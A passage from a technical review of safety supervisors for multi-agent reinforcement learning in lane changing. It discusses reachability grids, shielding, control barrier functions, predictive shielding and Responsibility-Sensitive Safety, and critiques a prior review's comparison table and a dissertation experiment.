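The program fills in the columns from left to right. In its first second of braking from 24 m/s, the car covers 20 m and slows to 16 m/s. From there it covers another 12 m in the next second, according to the first column, so the entry in the second column is 32 m. After three columns the numbers stop changing, and they equal the stopping distances v²/(2a). Each entry depends on entries for other speeds and distances, so the program has to keep the whole grid in memory, and the size of the grid depends on how many numbers describe the state:

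| Numbers in the state | Example | Cells at 10 values each | Cells at 101 values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One car and a wall | 100 | 10,201 |
| 3 | Gap to a leader, and both speeds | 1,000 | about 10⁶ |
| 6 | Robot arm with three joints | 10⁶ | about 10¹² |
| 20 | Five neighbouring vehicles | 10²⁰ | about 10⁴⁰ |
| 45 | Fifteen rockets in a chase | 10⁴⁵ | about 10⁹⁰ |

According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), when six numbers describe a state, storing one value for each cell of the finer grid takes several terabytes. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, puts the practical limit at five or six numbers and notes that even small problems take seconds to minutes to solve. Describing the five neighbours of a single CAV takes far more numbers than that.

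Lane changes add to the computation because drivers switch between distinct modes, such as keeping a lane and moving to another. In the grid method of *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), the computation grows with the square of the number of modes. If six human drivers on a two-lane road can each be heading for either lane, there are 64 modes, which multiplies the computation by up to 4,096.

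Newer methods do not use a grid. Feng and colleagues train a neural network to approximate V and report accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 numbers in the state, as many as 20 neighbouring vehicles would need. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) handles the fifteen rockets by random sampling, with about 7 MB of memory per iteration. Researchers can therefore compute an answer for problems of this size, but only an approximate one. As Derajić points out, a small error near the boundary can change the sign of V, so that an unsafe state counts as safe. No grid solution exists for the fifteen rockets, so nobody can check that result against one.

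### Rules that replace the list

A designer does not need a list of unsafe states if a rule can identify them. To decide whether the ego vehicle is too close to its leader, a rule needs the gap and the two speeds. A table with ten values for each would have only 1,000 cells, and a formula would replace the table and also cover the values in between. Fraichard's version of the stopping formula, which uses the closing speed, is such a rule for a leader that holds its speed.

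A lane change involves at least the leader, the new leader and the new follower. The gaps to these three vehicles, their speeds and the ego vehicle's speed make seven numbers. If each number is divided into ten levels, a joint table has ten million cells, while three separate rules with three numbers each need 3,000 cells in total.

Computer scientists met the same problem in checking digital circuits, where the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) represented sets of states by formulas instead of lists. For example, with four switches, the formula "(a and b) or (c and d)" describes 7 of the 16 possible combinations. Adding 63 switches that do not affect the formula increases the list to about 6 × 10¹⁹ combinations but leaves the formula unchanged. Burch, Clarke and colleagues stored such formulas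 compactly as graphs and verified models with more than 10²⁰ states, when methods that listed states one by one reached about 10⁸.

Burch and colleagues note that their method does not always prevent state explosion. It works well when a system has a regular structure, and traffic has some of this regularity, since the same laws of motion apply to every neighbour. Formulas over continuous quantities can cover infinitely many states. For instance, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) sets out to prove the safety of a robot among obstacles that may move in any continuous way up to a given speed. So even though the figure of 10²⁰ shows that there are too many unsafe states to list, it may still be possible to describe them.

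### Neighbours that come and go

Derajić derives why the safe set cannot be fixed beforehand, which Lenka and Bouroche's review does not. A robot discovers obstacles on the way, and they may move, so the safe set changes with every new observation. An engineer could compute it once, before the robot set off, if the surroundings were fully known and nothing in them moved.

The number of vehicles on a motorway also changes, and Lenka and Bouroche set no upper limit on the number of CAVs and HDVs. A grid for five particular neighbours does not cover a sixth. When a car overtakes and leaves the group of five that the ego vehicle observes, another car takes its place in the data. The recorded position then jumps from the first car's to the second's, and no equation of motion describes the jump.

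Engineers can avoid this by computing the unsafe states for one pair of vehicles at a time. They measure the other vehicle's position and speed relative to the ego vehicle, so a collision always corresponds to the same region around zero. One solution then covers every neighbour with the same dynamics and shape. A grid of four variables with ten values each has 10,000 cells.

Derajić also notes as a weakness that this approach does not directly represent the joint geometry of a scene. In the earlier example with a stationary car ahead and another car alongside, both pairwise checks wrongly classify the unsafe state as safe, and the vehicle crashes.

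A stricter check prevents this error by testing the same manoeuvre against every neighbour. If braking in lane avoids a collision with each neighbour, whatever that neighbour does within its limits, it avoids a collision with all of them. The check can be too cautious, because it counts a state as unsafe if the car could escape only by swerving and the program has not tested the swerve.

Not every vehicle further away needs its own check. A car three places ahead matters mainly because it may cause the leader to brake. If the rule assumes that the leader may brake as hard as its tyres allow at any time, the reason for the braking makes no difference. This reasoning fails only when the leader hits something and stops faster than brakes could stop it.

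### Drivers whose behaviour is in the code

Whether a state is unsafe depends on how the other drivers respond. No one has a formula for these responses on a real road, but the designers of a simulation wrote or chose one. The learning agent does not observe the constants of the driver models IDM and MOBIL, but anyone with access to the program can read all of them in the code.

The unsafe states of the simulation are therefore computable in principle, since all the information needed is available. To classify a state, a researcher could save it, try every sequence of ego actions from there, and check whether all of them end in a collision. With five actions and five decisions per second, a two-second look-ahead has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences. Trying them all takes a lot of computation for one state and is infeasible for 10²⁰ states.

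*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* states that determining the exact reachable set is in general undecidable for systems that combine continuous motion with switches between modes, which means that no algorithm can do it in every case. Simulated traffic is such a system, but a simulated episode ends after a fixed time and a computer stores positions with a limited number of digits, so a program that tried all possibilities would eventually finish.

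Random noise, such as Chen and colleagues added to the HDVs' driving, makes unsafe states only a little harder to define. A researcher who knows the range of the noise can still call a state unsafe if some noise within that range causes a collision whatever the ego vehicle does, or can estimate the probability of a collision.

So "very dynamic" does not explain why the unsafe states of a simulation should be unknown. The stronger reason for not relying on the simulation's code is that the result would be valid only for the simulated drivers. If the simulated driver behind brakes as soon as a car cuts in, a tight lane change may be safe in the simulation, but the same lane change ahead of a distracted human driver may end in a collision. A supervisor that had learned the unsafe states from the driver model would allow the lane change in both cases.

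### Learners that change during training

The HDVs follow the same formulas in every episode, but the other CAVs change their behavior as they learn. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

Suppose the ego vehicle has just moved into the left lane at 20 m/s. A leader close ahead also travels at 20 m/s, and the right lane is full, so the ego vehicle can neither speed up nor leave the lane. Another learning CAV is 8 m behind and travels at 25 m/s. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it closes 2.5 m of the gap before it slows to the ego vehicle's speed. At only 1 m/s², it would need 12.5 m, which is more than the 8 m available, so it hits the ego vehicle.

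If the follower's policy shifts from harder to gentler braking during training, a list of unsafe states based on its early behaviour will be wrong, even though neither the vehicles nor the road has changed.

Feng and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in methods that compute unsafe states by reinforcement learning. These methods simultaneously train a controller that tries to avoid failure, an adversary that tries to cause it, and an estimate of V. Each learns from the others while they change, and errors can accumulate over long horizons. Feng and colleagues reduce this problem by working backwards from the last time step, freezing the networks for each stretch of time before training those for the preceding one.

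For lane changing, the difficulty depends on how the designer defines "unsafe". In the example, the follower's current policy determines whether the ego vehicle can avoid the collision by itself. But whether the two CAVs could avoid it together depends on their brakes and steering, which training does not alter, so by that definition the state is safe throughout training. The unsafe states also stay the same in every episode if the designer cautiously assumes that a learning follower may do anything its controls allow.

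All the CAVs in Lenka and Bouroche's design also share one policy network, so the ego vehicle, unlike a human driver, has an up-to-date copy of its follower's policy. If it had the follower's observation too, it could calculate how likely each of the follower's actions is. No agent in the design has access to another's state information, but a radio message could supply the observation.

Lenka's experiments use two CAVs and six HDVs by default, so only one of the seven vehicles around a CAV changes its behaviour through learning.

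### What a vehicle cannot see

A CAV in mixed traffic can communicate with only a fraction of the vehicles around it, and its own sensors have limited range. In the simulator, the observation can also omit nearby vehicles. If it leaves out those behind the CAV, the data are the same whether a vehicle is following 3 m back or the road behind is empty. A lane change may be fatal in the first case and harmless in the second, so no list of unsafe observations can distinguish them.

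*Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (2018) shows that, to be safe, a robot must avoid inevitable collision states with respect to everything it has not observed. Otherwise, it is bound to crash in at least one possible environment that fits all its observations so far.

In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) treat every point at or beyond the edge of the robot's view as an object that may start moving towards the robot. If the robot cannot tell fixed objects from moving ones, they make the same assumption about every object it sees. Limited sight therefore makes the set of unsafe states larger, but the robot can still compute this set from what it sees.

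The simulator tracks the position of every vehicle, so during training a supervisor could use the full state while the policy receives data on only five neighbours. Nobody has the full state on a real road, so a supervisor built this way would need other sources of data there.

### No guarantee without assumptions

Uncertainty about what other drivers may do is harder to work around, because it limits what can be guaranteed even in theory. Bouraine and colleagues explain why nobody can guarantee in general that a robot in an unknown environment with moving objects will never collide. Even if the robot knows the objects' top speed, the region they might occupy eventually grows to cover the whole area, as in Fraichard's argument against allowing for every possible motion.

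Without a limit on speed, every state is unsafe, so the unsafe states are known. The robot could not plan even one second ahead. Bouraine and colleagues call such a limit the minimum knowledge needed for a model of the future that is both cautious and useful.

Earlier researchers had proved that a robot can always avoid collisions under stronger conditions. One result requires the robot's top speed to be a certain multiple of the top speed of the objects around it. Another requires objects to first appear beyond a distance that depends on their number, size and speed. Bouraine and colleagues consider such conditions rare in the real world. In motorway traffic, for example, a car is not several times as fast as the cars around it.

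Passive motion safety requires only that the ego vehicle is at rest if a collision happens. Even this guarantee can depend on assumptions about other traffic. Suppose the vehicle drives at 25 m/s on a road that is empty for the visible 150 m in each direction, and the only assumption is that nothing moves faster than 40 m/s. An oncoming car could be just out of sight, travelling at that speed. Braking at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 3.1 seconds to stop. The oncoming car could reach it after 2.8 seconds, when the ego vehicle is still moving at about 3 m/s, so the guarantee fails.

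If we also assume that nobody drives against the traffic, the worst possible hazard ahead is a stationary object 150 m away, and the ego vehicle can stop after 39 m. A car from behind would need at least 4.7 seconds to reach the place where the ego vehicle stops. The guarantee now holds, although the road, the vehicle and its observations are the same as before.

L'Espérance, Kazemi and Gupta drew a similar conclusion for robots that move among people indoors, in the workshop *Guaranteeing Motion Safety for Robots* at the 2011 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. They found that safety in unknown or partly known surroundings with moving objects is impossible to guarantee without further assumptions, even when the robot is not in a trap. A key reason was that some areas were hidden from the robot's sensors.

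These results concern strict guarantees over unlimited time. They do not rule out a supervisor that prevents most collisions, or one that guarantees safety as long as the other drivers stay within stated limits. At the same workshop, Aswani and colleagues pointed out that reachability analysis can compute guaranteed safe and unsafe states for any control scheme, including one that learns, if the disturbances and the vehicle's control inputs have known bounds. In traffic, the disturbances include the other drivers.

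### Four meanings of "not known"

Lenka and Bouroche say that there is no prior information about unsafe states. This could mean that nobody has given the agent this information, that nobody has listed the states, that nobody can compute them in time, or that nobody has specified them.

Their text fits the first meaning best. They write that in their design the learning algorithm has no access to information about unsafe states. The corresponding entry in Lenka's dissertation records that there is no such information, rather than stating this as a requirement. This describes the program correctly, but leaving the information out is a design choice. A designer could, for example, add a minimum gap to the action mask that Chen and colleagues used. The program therefore does not show that every supervisor for lane changing must work without prior information.

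Nobody has listed the unsafe states, and nobody will, because the joint state space has 10²⁰ cells or more. This rules out supervisors that need an explicit table of joint states, but not supervisors that apply a formula.

Whether the unsafe states can be computed in time depends on how exact the answer must be. An exact joint solution for five neighbours is infeasible, but a vehicle on the road only has to classify its present state and the states it may enter next. Derajić does the slow calculations in advance for many sample scenes and trains a network on the results. The robot then evaluates the network for each new observation, fast enough for a controller that may query it hundreds of times per second. This method lacks the guarantee of the exact one, so the premise about size holds only if the answer must be exact.

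The most serious problem on real roads is the lack of a specification of what behaviour the designer should allow for in other drivers. A faster computer or a better approximation cannot provide one. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* therefore lists each notion of safety with the assumptions it makes about the obstacles. In a simulation, the driver model provides this specification, but on a road the designer has to rely on assumptions, such as a top speed or a maximum deceleration, and a human driver can violate any that the laws of physics do not enforce.

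## Safety methods that must be given the safe set

A safety supervisor can block dangerous actions only if its designer has specified what counts as dangerous. Three established families of supervisor require different specifications: shielding uses a logical formula and a simplified model of the world, control barrier functions (CBFs) use a function that is positive where the system is safe, and predictive shielding uses a collision test and an emergency manoeuvre. Lenka and Bouroche reviewed all three for lane changing, along with Recovery RL, which learns from recorded violations.

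All three methods enforce a safe set, the states that the system must never leave. They differ in how much of this set the designer must work out and how much a program can compute.

### Shielding

A shield is a program between the learning agents and the simulator. It passes on safe actions and replaces the others. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended the method from one agent to several. They build a shield in five steps:

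1. The designer writes the safety requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. The simplest requirement is "always not unsafe", where the designer has to define "unsafe".
2. The designer supplies an abstraction, a coarse model with a finite number of states. It specifies which state follows from each combination of an observation and a joint action.
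3. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states, and combines it with the abstraction to form a game. In each round the environment picks an observation and the agents respond with a joint action. The agents lose if they ever reach an unsafe state.
4. The program computes the winning region, which contains the states from which the agents can avoid losing forever.
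5. The program turns this solution into the shield. If a joint action leads to the winning region, the shield passes it on. Otherwise the shield substitutes one that does, changing as few agents' actions as possible.

An agent whose action the shield has changed also receives a penalty, so that it learns to avoid such actions.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give an example in which two robots move along a row of six cells. The blue robot is in cell 3 and the orange one is in cell 4. The abstraction records only the difference between their positions, d = −1. The formula forbids d = 0, where both robots are in the same cell, and lists the joint actions that cause a collision from neighbouring cells. If the orange robot tries to move left while the blue one stays, the shield makes the orange robot stay as well.

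Some entries in that list are redundant, because the program could derive from the ban on d = 0 that orange must not move into blue's cell. But if the robots swap cells, d jumps from −1 to 1 without being 0. The shield prevents this collision only because the designers thought of it and included it in the formula.

In tests on four grid maps, two robots averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions after training without a shield and none with a shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a single shield for more than two robots on these maps, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. They therefore divided the space into blocks, each with its own shield, and a robot had to request permission to enter the next block. In two tasks with four robots, the unshielded learners collided about 207 times in one and 14,419 times in the other over 20,000 training episodes,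 while learners with block shields had no collisions.

Blocks would be harder to use on a motorway. On a grid, the robot can always stay in its cell when a shield blocks entry. A car at 25 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² travels another 39 m before it stops, so the shield would have to act at least that far before the border, and the car behind would have to brake too.

The game can in principle include HDVs as part of the environment, but the designer must then specify what they may do. Suppose an HDV approaches from behind 10 m/s faster than the ego vehicle, which can neither accelerate nor leave the lane. If the designer specifies in the abstraction that the HDV brakes at 5 m/s² or harder, it closes at most 10 m of the gap, so the winning region includes every gap above 10 m. If the HDV may brake at only 2 m/s², the limit is 25 m. If it may not brake at all, no gap is large enough. The program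 can solve all three games correctly, but the solutions don't show which assumption is right.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues point out that the abstraction can be much coarser than a full model. For a team of rescue robots, low-resolution satellite images of the terrain might be enough. But a coarse picture of a motorway, unlike one of terrain, is out of date within a second. Shielding needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, and this is missing for lane changing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced the single-agent method, names this requirement as the method's main downside.

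### Control barrier functions

Control engineers describe the safe set with a function h instead of an automaton. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it as

safe set = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }

The function is zero on the boundary of the set and negative outside. The designer also needs a model of how the state changes:

rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f describes what happens without any control input, and g describes the effect of the input u, such as acceleration or steering.

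The aim is forward invariance, which means that a system starting inside the set can always be kept inside it. A theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s states that a set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease at the boundary. A CBF extends this condition to the inside of the set, where h may decrease, but only slowly when it is close to zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. If α(h) = 0.5h, for example, h can fall no faster than half its current value per second, so it can approach zero but never become negative. The function h is a CBF only if, in every state, the vehicle has at least one input that satisfies the condition.

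The supervisor then solves a small optimisation problem at each moment. It looks for the input u closest to the one the policy has chosen:

minimise ½‖u − u_policy‖², subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

If the policy's input already satisfies the condition, it remains unchanged.

In the lane-changing scene from the first section, the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s, and its leader is 35 m ahead, measured from bumper to bumper, at 20 m/s. Suppose the designer wants a time headway of at least 1.2 seconds and sets

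h = gap − 1.2 × ego speed

This gives h = 35 − 30 = 5 m. The gap shrinks by 5 m per second, and accelerating at u m/s² lowers h by another 1.2u m per second. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition is −5 − 1.2u ≥ −2.5, so the car must brake at 2.1 m/s² or harder. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the supervisor replaces it with braking at 2.1 m/s², but it leaves braking at 3 m/s² unchanged.

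Several papers combine CBFs with reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) makes the correction a differentiable layer, so that training can account for its effects. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) estimates the unknown part of the dynamics during training with Gaussian processes, statistical models that also indicate how uncertain each estimate is. The method guarantees safety with high probability and was tested on car-following with radio links between vehicles. The designer still has to supply h, because the data only help estimate f and g.

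### What happens when h or the dynamics are wrong

A designer who knows only the failure set does not yet have a usable h. For example, a collision occurs when the distance to the nearest vehicle reaches zero, but that distance does not work as h. The rate at which it shrinks depends on the current speeds, and acceleration affects that rate only later, so the condition contains no u and does not determine how hard the car should brake.

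The headway function above contains the ego vehicle's speed, so it does limit acceleration. It fails in another way when a stationary car is 50 m ahead and the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s. The function has a value of 14 m, well inside the supposed safe set, but the condition requires braking at 19 m/s². If the ego vehicle can brake at only 8 m/s², no available input satisfies the condition. The headway function is therefore not a valid CBF for this vehicle and obstacle, and the guarantee does not apply.

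For a stationary obstacle, a function that works is

h = gap − v²/16

The second term is the stopping distance at 8 m/s². At 50 m, h is −6.25 m, which is correctly negative because braking can no longer prevent the collision. When h is zero or positive, full braking keeps it constant, so the car always has an input that satisfies the condition. But to find this function, the designer had to work out which states make a collision inevitable when the car can only brake. One formula is enough to do this for a stationary obstacle, but in traffic, finding those states is the problem the designer set out to solve.

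A correct formula can still fail if the model of the car is wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 6 m/s². At 30 m/s and 56.25 m from the obstacle, the function is zero, so the supervisor treats the state as safe and applies full braking. The car needs 75 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

If the error has a known limit, the designer can calculate how far the guarantee weakens. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a larger, relaxed set remains invariant despite disturbances. In the headway example, if the sensors overestimate the leader's speed by up to 1 m/s, h can fall to −2 m, which means the car follows up to 2 m closer than the rule allows. That is harmless if the rule includes a margin, but not if h = 0 is already the last state from which the car can avoid a crash. Ames and colleagues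 note that a CBF controller drives the system back to the safe set after noise or modelling errors have pushed it out, but this does not help once the vehicles have collided.

A lane change adds two difficulties, one of which is the new follower. If h is the gap behind the ego vehicle minus 1.2 times the follower's speed, the rate of change of h depends on both speeds and on the follower's acceleration, but not on the ego vehicle's acceleration. If the follower is a CAV, a supervisor can correct the follower's action rather than the ego vehicle's, but if it is an HDV, the designer needs a model of its driver, or at least a limit on its acceleration.

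The other difficulty is that the relevant neighbours change. Before the lane change, the headway function for the leader is 5 m. In the left lane, the new follower is 25 m behind at 25 m/s, so the same rule gives 25 − 30 = −5 m for that pair. Switching from one function to the other makes h jump from safe to unsafe, but the theory requires h to change smoothly. The function therefore has to account for the new follower before the ego vehicle leaves its lane.

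*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025), first presented at a 2023 conference, uses a similar handwritten function for highway-env, the simulator that Lenka used. Its safety index is positive in unsafe states and combines the distance to another vehicle with the speed at which the two approach each other. For vehicles in different lanes, the lengthwise part of that speed is set to zero so that the index does not treat ordinary overtaking as dangerous. As a result, until the ego vehicle is in the target lane, a car approaching fast in that lane affects the index no more than one that keeps its distance.

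Fischer and colleagues did not prove that their index keeps the vehicle in the safe set, and they used it as a cost during training instead of as a filter on actions. In 1,000 test episodes, the learned controller crashed or left the road in 31% of episodes in light traffic and 54% in dense traffic. A controller can therefore have a plausible safety function and still crash often, though these rates don't separate how much of the problem lay in the index from how much lay in the learning.

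### Predictive shielding

Predictive shielding avoids computing the whole safe set in advance. At each step, the program simulates what would happen if the agents carried out their next actions and then switched to an emergency manoeuvre. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, developed a version for several robots. It takes these inputs:

- a test for collisions, here a minimum distance between robots and from obstacles
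- a set of stable states, and a controller that keeps the robots safe in them indefinitely
- a recovery policy, which tries to bring the robots to a stable state
- a correct model of the dynamics, without randomness

In the experiments, a robot is stable when it is at rest and no robot has collided. The recovery policy brakes as hard as possible.

The program first assumes that every robot follows its learned policy for one step. From the resulting state, it simulates the recovery policy for up to 120 steps of 0.025 seconds, or three seconds in total, which is exactly the time a robot needs to stop from top speed. A robot counts as recoverable if it reaches a stable state without a collision. If all robots are recoverable, they carry out their learned actions. Otherwise, the program switches the unrecoverable ones to the recovery policy and simulates again.

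The program has to repeat the simulation because one robot's braking can endanger another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three robots. The middle robot is heading for an obstacle, so the program makes it brake. It would then collide with the robot on the right, so that robot has to brake too. The robot on the left can continue with its learned policy. If the program finds no suitable combination, it switches all robots to the recovery policy.

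This last option is always safe, provided the robots started in a recoverable state. At every step, the program accepts only actions after which the recovery policy still works. If it finds none, the robots continue the recovery manoeuvre that the previous check showed to be safe. The guarantee therefore holds for any number of steps, however poor the learned policy is.

In simulations with four robots and four obstacles, robots using the learned policy alone avoided collisions in fewer than half of their runs, although training had penalised collisions. With MAMPS, every run was collision-free. A simpler shield that made every robot brake whenever one was in danger was equally safe, but in many cases its robots reached their goals only about a tenth as often.

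MAMPS needs a test for collisions, which every traffic simulator already contains, and it finds out by simulation whether a particular state is recoverable. Designers can write its recovery policy by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did. Lenka and Bouroche object that in lane changing it is difficult to know all the unsafe states and to train a recovery policy, but MAMPS does not strictly require either.

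The harder requirement is the model of the other vehicles. MAMPS controls every robot it simulates, so it can compute how each will move in an emergency. Suppose the ego vehicle has just changed lanes at 25 m/s, with an HDV 25 m behind at the same speed. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 39 m. If the HDV starts braking at the same time at 6 m/s², it needs 52 m and stops 12 m behind the ego vehicle, so the state is recoverable. But if its driver takes one second to react, the HDV needs 77 m and hits the ego vehicle. Whether a supervisor allows this lane change therefore depends on the reaction time in its model of the HDV.

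The stable states are also a poor fit for a motorway, where a stopped car can still be hit from behind. A designer could instead define a stable state as following the leader at a safe distance. The ego vehicle would then not have to stop, but the designer would have to show that it can stay in such states whatever the leader does.

### The 2022 comparison

Lenka and Bouroche summarise their review in a table. "Model predictive control" is their name for the family that includes MAMPS:

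| | Shielding | Control barrier functions | Model predictive control | Recovery RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Controlled and uncontrolled agents together | Not yet supported | Not yet supported | Not yet supported | Not yet supported |
| Actions | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous and discrete |
| Model of the dynamics | Required beforehand | Assumed or estimated | Assumed or estimated | Learned |
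| Information about unsafe states | Required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Recovery policy | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |

The most important entry in the table is the one for CBFs, which lists information about unsafe states as "not required". Yet the review describes how designers specify safety with a function h whose non-negative values mark the safe set. Evaluating h at a state shows whether that state is in the safe set, so h contains the information that the table lists as unnecessary. Lenka also notes in the dissertation that Cheng and colleagues assume the CBF is known.

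The entry would be correct if "information" meant a list or recorded examples of unsafe states, since a CBF needs neither. By that standard MAMPS would not need such information either, because its collision test is also a formula, yet the table gives the two methods different entries.

The table also conflicts with the review's abstract, which states that none of the techniques can be applied directly because they require prior knowledge of unsafe states and recovery policies. According to the table, CBFs require neither, and shielding does not require a recovery policy. The discussion section is closer to the table, listing knowledge of unsafe states as an assumption of the other three methods and bounded system dynamics as the assumption behind CBFs.

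The entry on actions is wrong for shielding. In the grid-map experiments by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, robots chose among five discrete actions, and the method needs a finite set of actions to build the game. Shielding therefore meets the review's requirement for discrete actions. The entry "Supported" for several agents is correct but generous, because a single shield could not handle three robots.

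The table's row on uncontrolled agents describes what researchers had tested by then more than what the methods allow. A shield's game can treat HDVs as part of the environment, and a CBF can treat their accelerations as disturbances. Both methods require the designer to specify what the HDVs might do, but the table has no separate row for this requirement.

### An experiment that stopped before the safety test

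Lenka used the table to decide which method to implement. CBFs looked simplest because they appeared to need neither information about unsafe states nor a recovery policy. But they require continuous actions, and the lane-changing controller chose among discrete ones. Later supervisors for CAVs avoided this limitation, but Lenka changed the controller so that it set the steering angle and throttle directly.

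The experiment had two stages, each with two CAVs, six HDVs and 1,000 training episodes of at most 20 seconds. In the first, the CAVs used discrete actions, and Lenka reports that after about 350 episodes, the test episodes ran to their full length instead of ending in collisions. In the second, the CAVs used continuous actions. The rewards fluctuated but stayed strongly negative, and episodes kept ending early. The cars often left their lanes, and an extra reward for staying in the centre did not help. Lenka looked for the cause for more than a week, then abandoned this stage without adding the CBF.

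Even the success with discrete actions rests on little evidence. Lenka tested the controller every 200 episodes, so the figure of 350 probably comes from the line between the tests at 200 and 400. Each test had three episodes. A controller that crashes in 16% of episodes, the rate Chen and colleagues measured for unsupervised merging in heavy traffic, would pass a three-episode test without crashing 59% of the time. The result shows that the CAVs learned something about driving, but not that they were safe.

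The second stage provides no evidence about CBFs, because the controller that failed to train used no safety method. Lenka nevertheless describes the stage as highlighting the limitations of existing safety methods. The learning algorithm may not have been at fault, since it had kept a simulated pendulum upright with continuous actions. Lenka suspected the simulator's source code. However, Fischer and colleagues used a variant of the same algorithm to train a single vehicle in highway-env with continuous steering and acceleration. Their controller crashed often, but in light traffic it kept close to its target speed and lasted for 348 of 400 steps on average. Continuous control is therefore possible in highway-env, although Lenka's modified version with several learners may have contained its own fault.

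Lenka could still have tested the CBF after training failed, by comparing the failed controller's crash rates with and without the correction. The optimisation corrects whatever input it receives, so a valid CBF should prevent collisions even when the policy is untrained or random. The test would have required defining h for a lane change among HDVs, and the dissertation does not give such a function.

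### A nearly complete safe set, computed from a given one

Since the review, researchers have made it much easier to compute which states are recoverable. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) combines CBFs with the idea behind predictive shielding. The designer supplies the dynamics and a safe set that contains every state without a violation, even those from which the vehicle cannot avoid a later violation. The method uses these to construct a smaller set that the vehicle never has to leave.

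The construction starts with a small set of states around a steady state, called the base set, where a simple controller provably keeps the vehicle safe. The program then uses reinforcement learning to train a backup policy that brings the vehicle there from as many other states as possible. A run that reaches the base set in N steps without a violation receives a reward of βᴺ, where β is slightly below 1, and any other run receives zero. The backup policy therefore learns to arrive safely and, as a second priority, quickly.

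A state belongs to the computed set if the backup policy can take the vehicle from that state to the base set within a fixed time and without a violation. The program checks this by simulation, so nobody has to prove that the neural network behaves well in general. A second policy learns the actual task, and at every step a small optimisation corrects its action so that the backup policy remains available.

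Yun and colleagues tested this on a simplified vehicle described by its sideways position, speed and heading. The vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the lane centre while following a winding path that deviated by up to 2.5 m. It never left the safe set in 10,000 test episodes. With a predictive shield, it stayed safe in 97.8% of episodes, even though the shield could search further ahead for a recovery.

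Because the state had only three numbers, Yun and colleagues could also compute the largest possible invariant set on a grid and compare it with their own. In a separate study with a longer backup time, the learned set covered 98.18% of the largest one on the cross-section they evaluated, so the approximation took away very little of the vehicle's freedom of movement, at least in this small problem. The method again had no violations on a simulated quadrotor with ten numbers in its state, but Yun and colleagues do not report a comparison with the largest set for that case.

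The quadrotor experiments also show that the correction does not depend on successful training. Yun and colleagues found that no episodes remained safe when they removed the correction from a fully trained controller. All episodes remained safe when they added it only after training, though the quadrotor followed its path 41–45% less accurately than one trained with the correction.

The designer must still choose the safe set. For the lane-keeping vehicle, two fixed limits define it, one on the distance from the lane centre and one on the heading, and there are no other vehicles. With these limits, a lane change is a violation. If the designer widened the set to include the next lane, the method would treat that lane as safe even when another car was in it.

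To allow lane changes in traffic, the designer would have to define the safe set by the distances to other vehicles, which can be written as a formula. The backup policy would then need to reach a state that stays safe among moving cars, and the program would need to simulate those cars to check whether it does. Yun and colleagues write that their guarantees require a deterministic model of the dynamics or a differentiable simulator, and that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics. On a road with HDVs, this knowledge must include what their drivers may do.

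## Deriving unsafe states from limits on what other drivers do

If a designer assumes limits on what other drivers do, such as a maximum deceleration, a program can compute which states are unsafe, provided every driver keeps to those limits. It only has to do this for the scene around the vehicle, and it can repeat the calculation as the scene changes. Krasowski (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, calls this online verification. Offline verification would mean checking a trained policy in every traffic situation that could occur, and again after each change to the policy. Online verification doesn't require the list that Lenka and Bouroche found missing, but the designer has to choose the limits.

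### A safe distance from four limits

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) at Mobileye introduced a well-known set of limits, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a proof of safety because testing takes too long. To show that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, engineers would have to drive it for about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever they changed the planning software. Simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulator may reproduce human reactions to one policy well but fail on the next, if that policy makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses real drivers in a way nobody has modelled.

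RSS begins with one car following another. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car's driver or computer takes a moment to react, and the car may even be accelerating during that time. Four limits describe this case:

- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, its highest acceleration during that time
- b_rear, the lowest deceleration with which it brakes afterwards
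- b_front, the highest deceleration of the front car

During the response time, the rear car covers v_rear ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_rear + aρ. It then needs its stopping distance from that speed. The front car also moves on before it stops, which gives the rear car extra room. The gap must cover the difference:

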